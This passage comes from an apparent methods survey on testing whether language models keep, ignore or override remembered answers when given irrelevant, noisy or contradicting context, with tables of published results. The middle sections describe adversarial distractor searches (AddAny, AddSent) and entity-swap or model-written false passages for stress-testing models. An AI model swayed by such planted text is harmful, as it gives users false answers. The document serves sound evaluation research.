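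A related measure, the probability that a model assigns to the first word or fragment of its answer, can be high even when the answer is wrong. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs*, compared this probability with answer quality, scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with the correct answers. On facts that change over time, the basic version of Llama 2 had an average probability of 0.18 and a score of 17, a close match. The version trained for chat averaged 0.62 but scored only 28, and the newer Gemma 3 12B averaged 0.77 and scored 26. These are small models, and a first-word probability isn't the same as confidence expressed in words. Still, sorting questions by a cut-off such as 0.6 would count many wrong answers as known.

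An evaluator who needs to be certain that a model doesn't know the answers can write questions about events after its training cutoff. Published cutoffs are not exact, so the evaluator should check for leakage by asking the questions without any documents and looking for correct answers, as Thakur and colleagues do with their *Minecraft* questions. A correct answer doesn't always mean leakage, because the model may have guessed. For example, a model trained until June 2026 had probably read that Starmer was leaving and might guess his successor. This method can't supply questions whose answers the model does know, and the questions can't be reused for this purpose with newer models that have trained on the events.

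Invented names don't go out of date so quickly. Tighidet and colleagues took 100 Wikipedia introductions and replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with fictitious ones, checking by web search that the new names did not exist. The work took about 200 hours. All nine models they tested did worse on the fictitious versions when the answer depended on the replaced details, even though the text still contained everything they needed. The drops reached 15.7% on some types of question. Unfamiliar names seem to make reading harder, so an evaluator who uses real names for the known set and invented ones for the unknown set would measure that difficulty as well as the lack of knowledge.

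### Known answers that go unused

The closed-book probe shows that a model can produce an answer when the prompt contains only the question, but the same model may fail to produce it when the prompt contains other text.

In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) directly tested six models' scientific, factual and commonsense knowledge and discarded whatever each model got wrong. They then asked questions that depended on the remaining facts, this time with a context. All the questions were multiple-choice and included "unknown" as an option.

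In one test, the model was given one to four irrelevant documents and needed only a fact it had already shown it knew. The neutral instruction told it to combine the given information with its own knowledge. A stronger instruction told it to use its own knowledge because the information was insufficient, and the strongest made it write out what it knew before answering. The table shows how often each model chose "unknown" on one set of factual questions.

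| Model | Neutral | Told to trust its own knowledge | Told to state its knowledge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 6% | 6% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 13% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 18% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55% | 27% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 24% | 5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 81% | 42% | 5% |

Five of the six models therefore declined about half or more of the questions, though they had passed the closed-book check on the same facts. They still had the knowledge, since they almost never answered "unknown" when they had to state what they knew before answering.

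Useful text could have the same effect. Cheng and colleagues wrote questions that need one fact from the context and one from memory. For example, the context says that Z-man was born on Earth, and the question asks for the shape of the planet where Z-man was born. On the scientific questions, Llama 3.1 70B chose "unknown" 24% of the time with no context and 63% of the time with the helpful passage. It almost never chose "unknown" when the prompt supplied both facts, so it could do the reasoning. Cheng and colleagues read 200 cases in which this model had succeeded without the passage and failed with it. In 93.5% of them, the model had relied only on the passage and the answer options.

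Some of this effect may come from guessing. The questions generally offered the correct answer, one wrong answer and "unknown", so a model could easily pass the closed-book check by guessing. If it later answered "unknown", that would be accurate, because it never knew the answer. But guessing can't account for most of the effect, because accuracy reached about 80% for most models under the stronger instructions.

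The size of the effect also varies by subject. Jeripity Venkata cites the study as showing that models disregard the trained answer in over 60% of cases across three domains, but Cheng and colleagues give that figure only for scientific knowledge. With irrelevant documents and the neutral instruction, the GPT and Llama models still reached up to 80% accuracy on commonsense questions. All six models date from 2024 or earlier. Irrelevant text barely affected o1, the only one trained to reason at length before answering, and current models may resemble o1 more than the other five.

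An evaluator should still keep the affected questions in the known set, because the irrelevant-context test is meant to detect these failures. The questions also provide a control for the conflict test. If the up-to-date model drops "Burnham" after reading that Gordon Brown is the Prime Minister, it may have accepted the claim, or it may drop the name whenever the prompt contains a passage. Its answer when given the Civil Service passage helps to show which explanation is right.

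### How firmly a model holds a fact

A passage may override some facts a model knows more easily than others. Researchers often estimate how easily from the subject's popularity, usually measured by monthly Wikipedia page views, assuming that models saw popular subjects more often in training. Cheng and colleagues found support for this using passages that contradicted what the models remembered. For the most popular subjects, when GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B gave either the remembered answer or the passage's, they gave the remembered one nearly 80% of the time, almost double the rate for the least popular subjects.

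The effect of a subject's popularity depends on the set-up. When Jeripity Venkata placed a false sentence before the question, popularity made little difference for four of the five models. It mattered more when the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then switched to the false answer for 95% of the obscure subjects and 72% of the popular ones, though Gemini 2.5 Flash switched about 95% of the time for both. Part of the gap between obscure and popular subjects may be due to ignorance, because the analysis included questions that the models had answered wrongly closed-book and did not control for that. Fouilhé and colleagues measured popularity by how often country names appear in ordinary text. They found a clear effect in 17 of their 31 models and none in the two largest Qwen3 models, which may have seen so much text that they learned even rare facts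 well.

Popularity is a particularly poor guide to facts that change. The office of Prime Minister is a popular subject, but articles from different years name different people. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the number of edits to a fact in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, to estimate how likely it was to change. They then replaced the answer in a passage about each fact and measured how far the passage shifted the model's answers. For Llama 2, this shift had a correlation of −0.27 with the number of edits, but only 0.10 with popularity and 0.003 with the variety of the model's answers across ten samples. Changeable facts were harder to update than static ones, with Llama 2 adopting the replacement answer for 61% of them, compared with 78% of static facts.

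There are reasons to be cautious about that finding. A correlation of −0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation. The models also failed to answer most of the questions. Even after Dey and colleagues fixed a scoring error that had understated closed-book accuracy, Llama 2 correctly answered only 23% of the static questions and 18% of the changeable ones. An edit also does not always mean a fact has changed. A film's director stays the same however often the entry is edited, and 1,369 of the 2,495 facts labelled changeable had an edit count of just two, which could reflect a correction or a change of spelling.

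Another dataset, MuLan, classifies facts by type of relation, so the holder of an office counts as changeable and a place of birth does not. The MuLan paper concluded the opposite, that changeable facts are easier to update. Dey and colleagues reproduced both results, then applied MuLan's test, which uses only facts the model already answers correctly and confidently, to both datasets. The chat version of Llama 2 accepted the new answer for 52% of changeable facts and 39% of static ones in MuLan, but for 27% and 44% in DynamicQA. Dey and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear whether changeable facts are easier to update.

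Popularity and edit counts therefore cannot replace the closed-book probe, though both are easy to record alongside it. For facts that change, a dated list of past answers is more useful. It shows whether the fact has changed and whether a wrong closed-book answer, such as "Starmer", was once correct.

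## Testing whether the answer survives noise and irrelevant text

After storing the closed-book answers, the evaluator adds text to the prompt, starting with text that should not change the answers. Two tests use such text, and a model can pass one and fail the other.

The distractor test adds text irrelevant to the question to the right passage, such as the sentence about Greater Manchester after the news of Burnham's appointment. The answer should stay correct. The evaluator compares it with the model's answer to the passage alone, since a model that misreads the clean passage would fail anyway.

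The irrelevant-context test leaves out the right passage. The model might see only the text about the Civil Service, and the evaluator compares its answer with the one it gave closed-book. If the model already knew the answer, it should keep it, unless the answer key is context-only. If it didn't know, the text should not lead it to invent an answer. A model would fail if it said it didn't know who chairs a small charity, then read a page that mentions the charity's accountant and gave the accountant's name.

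A model that copies whatever looks most like an answer can do well on the distractor test as long as the right passage stands out, but it will do badly on the irrelevant-context test, where every name it could copy is wrong. Separating known from unknown questions also matters in the distractor test, because a model can answer a known question from memory without finding the right sentence. The unknown questions therefore better measure whether it can find that sentence.

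### Distractors chosen to do damage

The harshest method is to search for the words that hurt a particular model most. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, called it AddAny and ran it on SQuAD, where every paragraph contains the answer to its question. It works as follows:

1. Draw ten words at random from the 1,000 most common English words and put them after the paragraph.
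2. Pick one of the ten positions. Try 20 random common words there, and also every word in the question.
3. Run the model on each version and read off the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Keep the word that lowers the expected score most.
4. Repeat for the other positions, going through all ten up to six times. Stop as soon as the model's top answer shares no words with the correct one.

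The resulting text is gibberish, but it lowered the average score of four models from 75.7 to 6.7. Jia and Liang scored answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct answer. A version of the search limited to common words lowered the average only to 46.1, so words taken from the question caused much of the drop.

These strings transfer poorly between models. A string built against one model cut that model's score to 7.6 but left another model's at 57.1. An evaluator therefore has to run the search separately on each model to compare them fairly. The search also needs the model's probabilities, which many companies don't release. Shaier and colleagues adapted AddAny for their own distractor test, searching for words that made the correct answer less likely, but had to leave out GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because they lacked access to those probabilities.

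Jia and Liang's other method, AddSent, produces a readable sentence that looks like an answer to the question. They illustrate it with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. Change the question so that it asks about something else. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. Take a fake answer of the same grammatical type from a fixed list. Here it is "Central Park".
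3. Combine them into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five people correct the grammar, and have three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or that contradicts the true answer.

The method then tries every surviving version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. For the Prime Minister question, it might add "The Prime Minister of Australia is Jeff Dean", since Jeff Dean is its stock name for a person. The sentence is false, but it isn't about the United Kingdom, so it shouldn't affect the answer.

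Across sixteen models, AddSent lowered the average score from 75.4 to 36.4. When Jia and Liang added one of the approved sentences at random, the average was about 47. Human readers lost only 3.4 points on that version, so the sentences were not confusing in themselves. In 96.6% of the failures Jia and Liang examined, the models took their answer from the added sentence.

These results are from 2017, and the models were small networks built for reading tests. The methods still expose weaknesses, but AddAny adds ten words picked to defeat a particular model, which search engines don't return. A low AddAny score shows that some string can break the model, but it doesn't measure how often real text will. AddSent is closer to real text, since pages about other countries' prime ministers are common, but it still exaggerates the risk by choosing the worst of several sentences.

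### Distractors that resemble real prompts

People often include irrelevant details in their questions. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, tested the effect of such details using school arithmetic problems. One problem says that Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and asks for Jessica's age. They added a sentence comparing Jessica's age with that of Claire's father twenty years ago, which doesn't affect the solution.

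They started with 100 problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and used templates to add one sentence to each. The added sentences varied in whether they were on the problem's topic, whether their characters were related to those in the problem, and whether their numbers were similar in size to the problem's numbers. This produced 58,052 examples. Some combinations are less natural than others. For example, a template about shoe sizes can be filled with a number in the thousands.

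With basic prompts, Codex and GPT-3.5 solved every variant of no more than 18% of the problems they had solved before irrelevant text was added. This measure is strict because one wrong variant counts as failure on the whole problem. A model that got 95% of variants right, with mistakes falling at random, would solve all 40 variants of a problem only about 13% of the time. The figure therefore shows that the models were inconsistent, but not that they usually failed. The size of the number in the added text made little difference, while whether the text shared words with the original problem mattered more.

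Yang, Huang and colleagues gained finer control in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) by generating each problem from a graph of its reasoning steps and inserting distractors at chosen places. Irrelevant text still significantly affected the models they tested, leading them to follow the wrong steps and make more arithmetic mistakes.

For a retrieval system, the most realistic distractors are passages that the search component ranks highly but that lack the answer. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, give the example of a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse and a passage about the colour of his first wife's horse. To build their test, they:

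1. cut Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each;
2. ran a search for each question and discarded any passage that contained the correct answer;
3. put the highest-ranked of the remaining passages in the prompt, along with one passage known to hold the answer.

The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 answered 56.4% of the questions correctly when given only the right passage. Adding one distracting passage cut this to 42.8%, and adding ten cut it to 37.2%, even with the right passage placed next to the question.

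In practice, the prompt may not contain the right passage. The search component that Cuconasu and colleagues used found a passage containing the answer among its top ten results for only 61% of the questions. For the other 39%, the model would have received only irrelevant context, so an evaluator of a retrieval system needs to test the model both with and without a passage that contains the answer.

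*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) tests each question with and without the evidence needed to answer it. Three people wrote 54 questions about invented companies, products and people, so that no model could already know the answers. Each question comes with at least eight passages of roughly 500 tokens (words or word fragments). Up to three contain the evidence, and the others are related to the question but don't support an answer. When the evidence is removed, the model should say that it cannot answer.

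No model that Itai and colleagues tested scored above 90% overall, but noise may not be the reason, because many of the questions also require the model to read tables, do calculations or combine documents. The test has no version with only the useful passages for comparison. Running one would take little extra work and would show how many of the errors come from the extra text.

### Easy and hard irrelevant contexts

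Shaier and colleagues use random passages as irrelevant context. These are available for almost any dataset, and the original answer key still applies, so the evaluator can tell whether the model kept a correct answer. But random passages are unrealistic, because search engines rarely return text on a completely different subject.

Li and colleagues distinguish these "easy" irrelevant contexts from "hard" ones, which share the question's topic and sometimes mention the same people or places. They take hard contexts from two datasets. In SQuAD 2.0, human annotators marked whether a paragraph answers the question. TriviaQA is a set of quiz questions with retrieved documents and many alternative wordings of each answer, and Li and colleagues keep the documents that contain none of those wordings.

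For the Prime Minister question, a paragraph about volcanoes would be an easy irrelevant context, and the Civil Service passage would be a hard one. If a model ignores the volcano paragraph, that is only weak evidence that it can ignore irrelevant text. An evaluator should report results for easy and hard contexts separately, because an average would depend on how many of each the test included.

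### Whether random or same-topic text does more harm

Li and colleagues reported in 2022 that irrelevant context strongly interfered with the models T5 and PaLM, especially when it was on the question's topic. Shaier and colleagues compare this result with *DisentQA* (Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues, 2022), which found that random text is harder for models in some settings. The two findings come from different comparisons, so they need not contradict each other.

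Aharoni and colleagues trained models to say "unanswerable" when the context held no answer. The models did so 100% of the time when the context was empty, but two of them did so only 27.7% and 35.6% of the time when it was a random passage. Further training with altered passages raised those rates above 99%.

The model that scored 35.6% gave two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory. With random passages, the two were identical 64.3% of the time, which accounts for almost every case in which it failed to say "unanswerable". In those cases the model was presenting its remembered answer as if it came from the passage, rather than being misled by the random text. Under Li and colleagues' rule, giving the remembered answer is correct when the passage is irrelevant.

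Cuconasu and colleagues compared random text with same-topic text directly. They gave Llama 2 ten extra passages and put the passage containing the answer next to the question. It scored 55.8% when the extra passages were random and 37.2% when they were on the same topic. This supports Li and colleagues, and the earlier experiments suggest that same-topic text does more harm because it contains plausible wrong answers. When the models Jia and Liang tested answered wrongly, they nearly always took the answer from the look-alike sentence.

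*The Power of Noise* found, surprisingly, that random text sometimes helped. With four retrieved passages, adding random ones raised Llama 2's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, a relative gain of 35%, which is the paper's headline figure. Cuconasu and colleagues tentatively linked the gain to how a model spreads its attention over the prompt, and they advised filling the prompt with random documents.

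Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, repeated the experiments and found a simpler explanation. The original setup told models to answer in at most five tokens, gave them a code for "no answer", and cut every response off after 15 tokens. It also didn't use the chat format that some of the models had trained on. The new experiments used that format, raised the cutoff to 100 tokens, and removed the length request and the "no answer" code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the right passage alone and with 14 random passages before it.

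| Model | Original set-up, right passage only | Original set-up, 14 random passages added | Revised set-up, right passage only | Revised set-up, 14 random passages added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon3 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

In the original set-up, when Llama 3 was given only the right passage, most of its responses were blanks followed by a scrap of the instruction, such as "extract max 5 tokens". Adding random text happened to stop this, which raised its measured accuracy by 53 points. In the revised set-up, random passages lowered every model's score by between 0.2 and 2.6 points.

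Random text therefore does little harm to these models but does not reliably help them. The models have only seven or eight billion weights, and stronger ones would presumably lose even less. The size of the harm from same-topic text is less certain. Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced that harm with the original prompt but tested the revised set-up only with random text. Some of Llama 2's fall from 56.4% to 37.2% may therefore also come from cut-off or malformed responses.

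### Refusals caused by noise

Noise can also make a model abstain. Cheng and colleagues saw this in models from 2024 and earlier, and more recent models do it too.

MuninAI is software that lets a research group run an assistant over its own collection of papers. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (*MuninAI*, 2026) tested it on 199 multiple-choice questions about biology papers in the collection. In one condition, the prompt contained only the question. In another, it also contained the abstracts of the five papers that best matched the question. Abstracts often omit the measurement needed to answer a question, so much of this text was on topic but unhelpful.

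The abstracts raised the abstention rate from 22.6% to 74.9% for Qwen3.6 and from 4.0% to 49.8% for Qwen3.8. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 12.6% for Qwen3.6 and from 38.7% to 21.1% for Qwen3.8. Both models would have scored better with no documents. Fischer and colleagues explain that the models treated the abstracts as authoritative and declined to answer from memory when the value was missing.

The figures show little sign that abstaining mainly removed wrong answers, which is what would make it valuable. Qwen3.8 gave 77 right answers and 114 wrong ones without documents, and 42 right and 58 wrong with the abstracts, so both fell by nearly half. For Qwen3.6, right answers fell from 67 to 25 and wrong ones from 79 to 25.

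These figures don't show how much knowledge the abstracts suppressed, because with multiple-choice questions some of the lost right answers must have been lucky guesses, and a model loses no knowledge when it stops guessing. An evaluator could estimate the suppressed knowledge by comparing only the questions that the model answers correctly every time when asked repeatedly without documents. Abstentions on those questions would be real failures, unless the answer key is based only on the supplied context.

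The answers could still be found. When Fischer and colleagues let Qwen3.8 search repeatedly, read whole papers and use the web, it answered 87.4% of the questions correctly and abstained on only 7.5%. If a retrieval system can search again, doing so is a better response to unhelpful text than guessing or abstaining.

A third model, gpt-oss-20b, shows why evaluators need to count abstentions separately from missing answers. Its accuracy also fell from 40.7% to 10.1% when it received the abstracts, but its abstention rate rose only from 3% to 6%. In 162 of the 199 cases, it ended its turn without giving a final answer. Counting these as abstentions would have wrongly made the model look extremely cautious.

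The prompt's instructions can also cause refusals. In one prompt, Mazuryk and colleagues told models to reply "Unsure about answer" if they weren't sure. With the right passage as the only document, all five models scored 3 to 11 points lower than with the revised prompt in the table. The prompts differed in other wording too, so the permission to refuse may not explain the whole gap. An evaluator should first measure the refusal rate on clean passages, then attribute only the increase over that rate to noise.

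### Checks for a faulty test

A distractor sometimes contains the right answer, which makes the test too easy. Searching for the exact answer will catch "Andy Burnham" but not "the former mayor of Greater Manchester", so the evaluator should also search for alternative names and have someone read a sample. Jia and Liang checked 100 of their added sentences by hand and found one that still contradicted the correct answer, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

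A distractor can also contain a rival answer, especially if it comes from a search engine. Cuconasu and colleagues required that a distracting passage not contain the correct answer. For the Prime Minister question, a 2025 article about "Prime Minister Keir Starmer" would meet that requirement, but it contradicts the passage about Burnham. The prompt would then contain an inter-document conflict, and a model that answered "Starmer" would have failed a test of handling conflicts rather than one of ignoring irrelevant text. For facts that change, the evaluator should search the distractors for every past answer as well as the current one.

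Prompts that are too long can also distort the test. Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in, and a program may silently cut off the excess. If the right passage is cut, the model will seem to have been distracted when it never saw the evidence. Cuconasu and colleagues left out combinations that exceeded a model's limit. Testers can also save each final prompt and check that it still contains the whole passage and the question.

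A short limit on response length can also make a model look badly distracted by irrelevant text, because it cuts responses off. When Mazuryk and colleagues gave Llama 3 the proper chat format but kept the 15-token limit, adding 14 random passages to the right one lowered its accuracy from 67.5% to 35.2%. The limit had cut off 73.6% of its wrong responses with the random passages and 46.0% without them. With the same prompt and a 100-token limit, the same passages raised its accuracy slightly, from 77.7% to 80.8%.

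The position of the right passage can matter more than the noise. In Cuconasu and colleagues' tests, adding 14 random passages raised Llama 2's accuracy from 56.4% to 58.6% when the right passage came last, next to the question. When the right passage came first, accuracy fell to 35.3%. Itai and colleagues shuffle the passages for every question, so no single position decides the result. Testing the right passage separately at the beginning, middle and end takes more runs, but it shows whether the system would improve if its search component put the best passage last.

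## Testing whether the answer changes when the context contradicts memory

A model should not change its answer because of irrelevant text, but under a context-first key it should switch when a passage supports a different answer. To test this, the evaluator takes a question with a stored closed-book answer, adds a passage that supports a different answer, and records which of the two the model gives.

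Most of the work in this test is making passages that contradict the model's memory. Researchers have made them in several ways, and the method affects the results so strongly that two well-known papers reached opposite conclusions about whether language models use the context they receive.

### Swapping the answer in a passage

The most popular method, entity substitution, replaces the name that answers the question with another name. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, automated it. Their procedure has four steps:

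1. Find questions whose answer is a named entity. A program labels each answer and keeps only people, places, organisations, dates and numbers.
2. Choose a replacement according to a policy, such as "another person from the same dataset".
3. Replace every mention of the original answer in the passage, and make the replacement the new correct answer.
4. Have people read a sample to check the grammar and whether the passage now supports the new answer.

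One of their questions asks whom the United States fought in the First World War. The country declares war on Germany in the original passage and on Taiwan in the altered one. Step 3 has to replace every mention of Germany, because a single leftover would make the passage support both answers.

The policy in step 2 determines what the test measures. The table shows how each policy changes a passage in which Saint Peter guards the gates of heaven. It also shows the grades that Longpre and colleagues gave to samples of 80 to 100 altered passages. To grade correctness, the grader marked the words that answered the question, and the program compared them with the intended answer.

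| Replacement policy | Who guards the gates | Fluent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original passage) | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
| Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| Same type, from the same dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Same type, of a chosen popularity | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Different type | The United Nations | 16% | Not graded |

The ordinary conflict test replaces one person named in the context with another. Varying the replacement's popularity, measured in Wikipedia page views, shows whether a model accepts a famous name more readily than an obscure one. Replacing the person with something of a different type, such as a date, makes the context nonsensical and tests whether the model still repeats the replacement.

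The alias policy is a useful control because the original and substituted names, such as Saint Peter and Simon Peter, refer to the same entity and so don't conflict. Longpre and colleagues tested a T5 model on questions it had answered correctly before the edit. After an alias swap, at least 15% of its answers matched neither name. In a sample of these answers, 40% were the original answer in slightly different words. The rest suggest that editing a passage can change a model's answer even when the facts stay the same.

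The automatic swaps scored 80–87% on correctness, against 91% for the originals. Human readers therefore missed the intended answer in up to a fifth of the altered passages, and a model's failure on those passages reveals little. Some of the faulty passages are easy to spot. In one, the River Jordan became the "His Airness River", apparently because a program took "Jordan" for the basketball player. In another, the restaurant name "El Pollo Loco" is said to mean "Chile".

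### The memorization ratio

With an altered passage, a model can give the original answer, the substitute or something else. Longpre and colleagues summarise the outcome with the memorization ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

p_o is the share of questions for which the model gives the original answer, and p_s is the share for which it gives the substitute. Suppose a model answers 200 questions correctly with the unaltered passages. With the altered ones, it gives the original answer 60 times, the substitute 90 times and some other answer 50 times. Then p_o is 0.30, p_s is 0.45, and the ratio p_o / (p_o + p_s) is 0.30 / 0.75, or 40%.

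The ratio leaves out the 50 other answers. A model that gave 8 original answers, 12 substitutes and 180 others would also score 40%, although 90% of its answers were neither the original nor the substitute. An evaluator should therefore report all three shares. Longpre and colleagues also tested a model that could only copy words from the passage. Its ratio was close to zero, as expected with the original answer removed from the text, but it still gave a third answer at least 15% of the time, and 27% of the time on questions about news articles.

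Strict matching inflates the "other" share. Longpre and colleagues read 40 "other" answers to same-type swaps and found that 20% were the original or the substitute in different words. Nearly half of the 40 appeared nowhere in the passage.

The ratio also depends on which questions are included. Longpre and colleagues used those the model had answered correctly with the original passage. These aren't all known questions, because a model can answer correctly by reading the passage without remembering anything. It then has no remembered answer to give when the name changes. Their T5 model, trained on the Natural Questions dataset, had a ratio of 29.5% on the training questions but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never appeared in the training set. The low figure probably reflects missing memories more than careful reading. Calculating the ratio only on questions the model answers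 correctly closed-book avoids this problem.

### What the 2021 experiments found

The result that attracted most attention was that larger models relied more on memory. Longpre and colleagues trained versions of T5 with between 60 million and 11 billion weights. On questions from the training set, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest, with no sign of levelling off. If the trend had continued, much larger models would have ignored their documents most of the time.

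Training also affected how much the models relied on memory. Each training question came with a passage from a search component, and models relied more on memory when fewer of those passages contained the answer. A model that often sees useless passages in training may learn to answer without them. Training only on passages that contained the answer reduced reliance on memory, as did mixing altered passages into the training data.

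Later work only partly supports the size trend. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models and found that larger ones gave the memorised answer more often (rank correlation 0.53). But many of the small models had no memorised answer to give, and rewording the question could reverse a large model's preference between memory and context.

### Conflicting passages written by a language model

Shaier and colleagues use DistilBERT, a small language model trained to fill in missing words, to generate replacement answers. They blank out the original answer where it appears word for word in the passage and use the model to generate ten candidates for the gap. They discard any candidate identical to the original answer, which leaves up to ten altered passages per question. In multiple-choice questions, they replace one of the wrong options with the new answer and keep the original answer as an option.

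The altered sentence should read smoothly, because DistilBERT chooses words that fit. But a word can fit without answering the question, such as "He", a likely candidate for the blank in "____ became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026". Discarding only exact matches with the original answer also lets synonyms through, so a model that sensibly gives the original answer may be marked wrong.

A conflict test needs the unknown questions too, because altering a passage can lower accuracy even when the model has no correct answer in memory. On known questions from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the six multiple-choice models scored 97–99.5% with the original passages and 63–75% with the altered ones, a drop of 24 to 34 points. Accuracy on the unknown questions also fell, by 18 to 27 points. For each model, the drop was only 6 to 9 points larger on the known questions. Memory may account for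 somewhat more than that difference, since the known set contains lucky guesses and a model can also repeat a wrong answer from memory. The rest of the drop probably comes from damaged passages and confusing options.

When Shaier and colleagues added distractors from their version of AddAny to the altered passages, the accuracy of DistilBERT, one of the models they tested, fell from 73% to 1% on the known SciQ questions.

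Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, dropped the original passage altogether and had a model write a new one:

1. Ask the model under test a question closed-book, and have it write a paragraph of background that supports its answer.
2. Choose a different answer of the same type, and have ChatGPT write a paragraph of invented evidence for it.
3. Use a second program to check that each paragraph really supports its answer. The program was right in 99% of the 200 cases that people checked.
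4. Show the model its own paragraph and ask the question again. Drop the question if the answer changes, since the model's belief was not firm.

One resulting paragraph presents Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites the government's official website and mentions the royal palace there. The model then chooses between its remembered answer, the new answer and "uncertain".

The checks cut PopQA, a set of 14,267 simple questions about people, places and creative works, to 9,544 questions for GPT-4 and only 3,787 for Vicuna-33B. Each model was therefore tested on a different set of questions, covering the facts it recalled most consistently.

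Some of the invented paragraphs are true, because Xie and colleagues used the true answer as the alternative when the model's closed-book answer was wrong. GPT-4 got almost half of the PopQA questions wrong closed-book, so many of its "conflicting" passages were corrections. A high rate of switching on such a test includes both cases where the passage corrected the model and cases where it misled the model, and an evaluator should report the two separately.

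### Why the two papers disagreed

Longpre and colleagues concluded that models rely too much on memory, but Xie and colleagues concluded that they are highly receptive to outside evidence, even when it contradicts their memory. On PopQA, when two paragraphs supported the new answer and none supported the old one, the memorization ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and at most 15.8% across all eight models.

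Xie and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the quality of the passages, and they have good evidence because they tried both methods on the same models. When the passages had swapped names, the models often kept their original answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. The same models usually changed their answers when given newly written paragraphs.

In their example of a swapped passage, London is the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." The surrounding details still point to the old answer, and a careful human reader would also suspect a mistake. Their program replaced only exact matches, so part of a name could also remain. The 2021 experiments hint at a similar problem. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date with a piece of text, their model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions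 like those it had trained on.

*MemoReason*, the benchmark with fictitious versions of Wikipedia introductions, offers some indirect support. Tighidet and colleagues also replaced only some of the names and numbers, under rules that kept parts adding up to their totals and events in order. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose towards half, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. Half-altered documents, where familiar names appear alongside false facts about them, were harder than wholly invented ones.

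Repetition, as well as coherence, can make a model more likely to answer from the context, and a written paragraph usually repeats the new answer several times. Fouilhé and colleagues found that a fluent paragraph produced a higher rate of context-based answers than a single false sentence in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points. But with the Pythia models, writing the false sentence twice was enough to bring the rate to 85–97%. Unrelated text can also change the rate. Placing a paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised it from 29% to 93% for one Pythia model and lowered it by 38.8 percentage points for one Ministral model.

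Xie and colleagues compared two kinds of background paragraph, so length is unlikely to explain their result. Length could matter more when comparing results from a paper that used short edits with results from one that used long paragraphs.

The models also differed. The 2021 T5 models were trained on the dataset that supplied many of the test questions, with passages that did not always contain the answer, which encouraged them to answer from memory. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were trained to follow instructions and were prompted to use the evidence. Comparing the two papers therefore changes the passages, models, instructions and answer format all at once.

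The type of question also matters. Vicuna-7B's ratio was 1.7% on PopQA but 44.9% on StrategyQA, whose true-or-false questions require several steps of reasoning. Xie and colleagues read 50 cases in which models had kept their answers. In 34 of them, the evidence was ambiguous, common sense was hard to override or the question suggested its own answer, so many of the apparent refusals to update were faults in the test.

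### Five models under different instructions

In May 2026, Jeripity Venkata tried to reconcile such findings by separating three situations. In the first, the model sees a single document and nothing prompts it to consider its own answer. In the second, it has both its own answer and the document to consider. In the third, the instructions specify which source to use.

The experiment used 450 PopQA questions, divided equally between obscure, middling and popular subjects. For each one, a program picked a wrong answer of the right kind and turned it into a flat statement, such as a sentence naming the wrong director of a film. Five models answered under several conditions, in 9,970 calls altogether:

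- the question alone, to get the closed-book answer;
- the false sentence, then the question;
- the same, after a reminder in the prompt of what the model had said earlier;
- a conversation in which the model's own answer appears as its previous turn, and the user then presents the false sentence;
- for 100 of the questions, the false sentence with an instruction to use only the document, or only the model's own knowledge.

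The table gives the closed-book accuracy and then the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence.

| Model | Closed-book accuracy | Sentence alone | With a reminder | After its own earlier answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
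| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

A single sentence with no supporting evidence changed nearly every answer from four of the five models, so a model does not need a persuasive paragraph to change its answer. Instructing the models to answer only from the document raised the rate of changed answers to 100% for all five.

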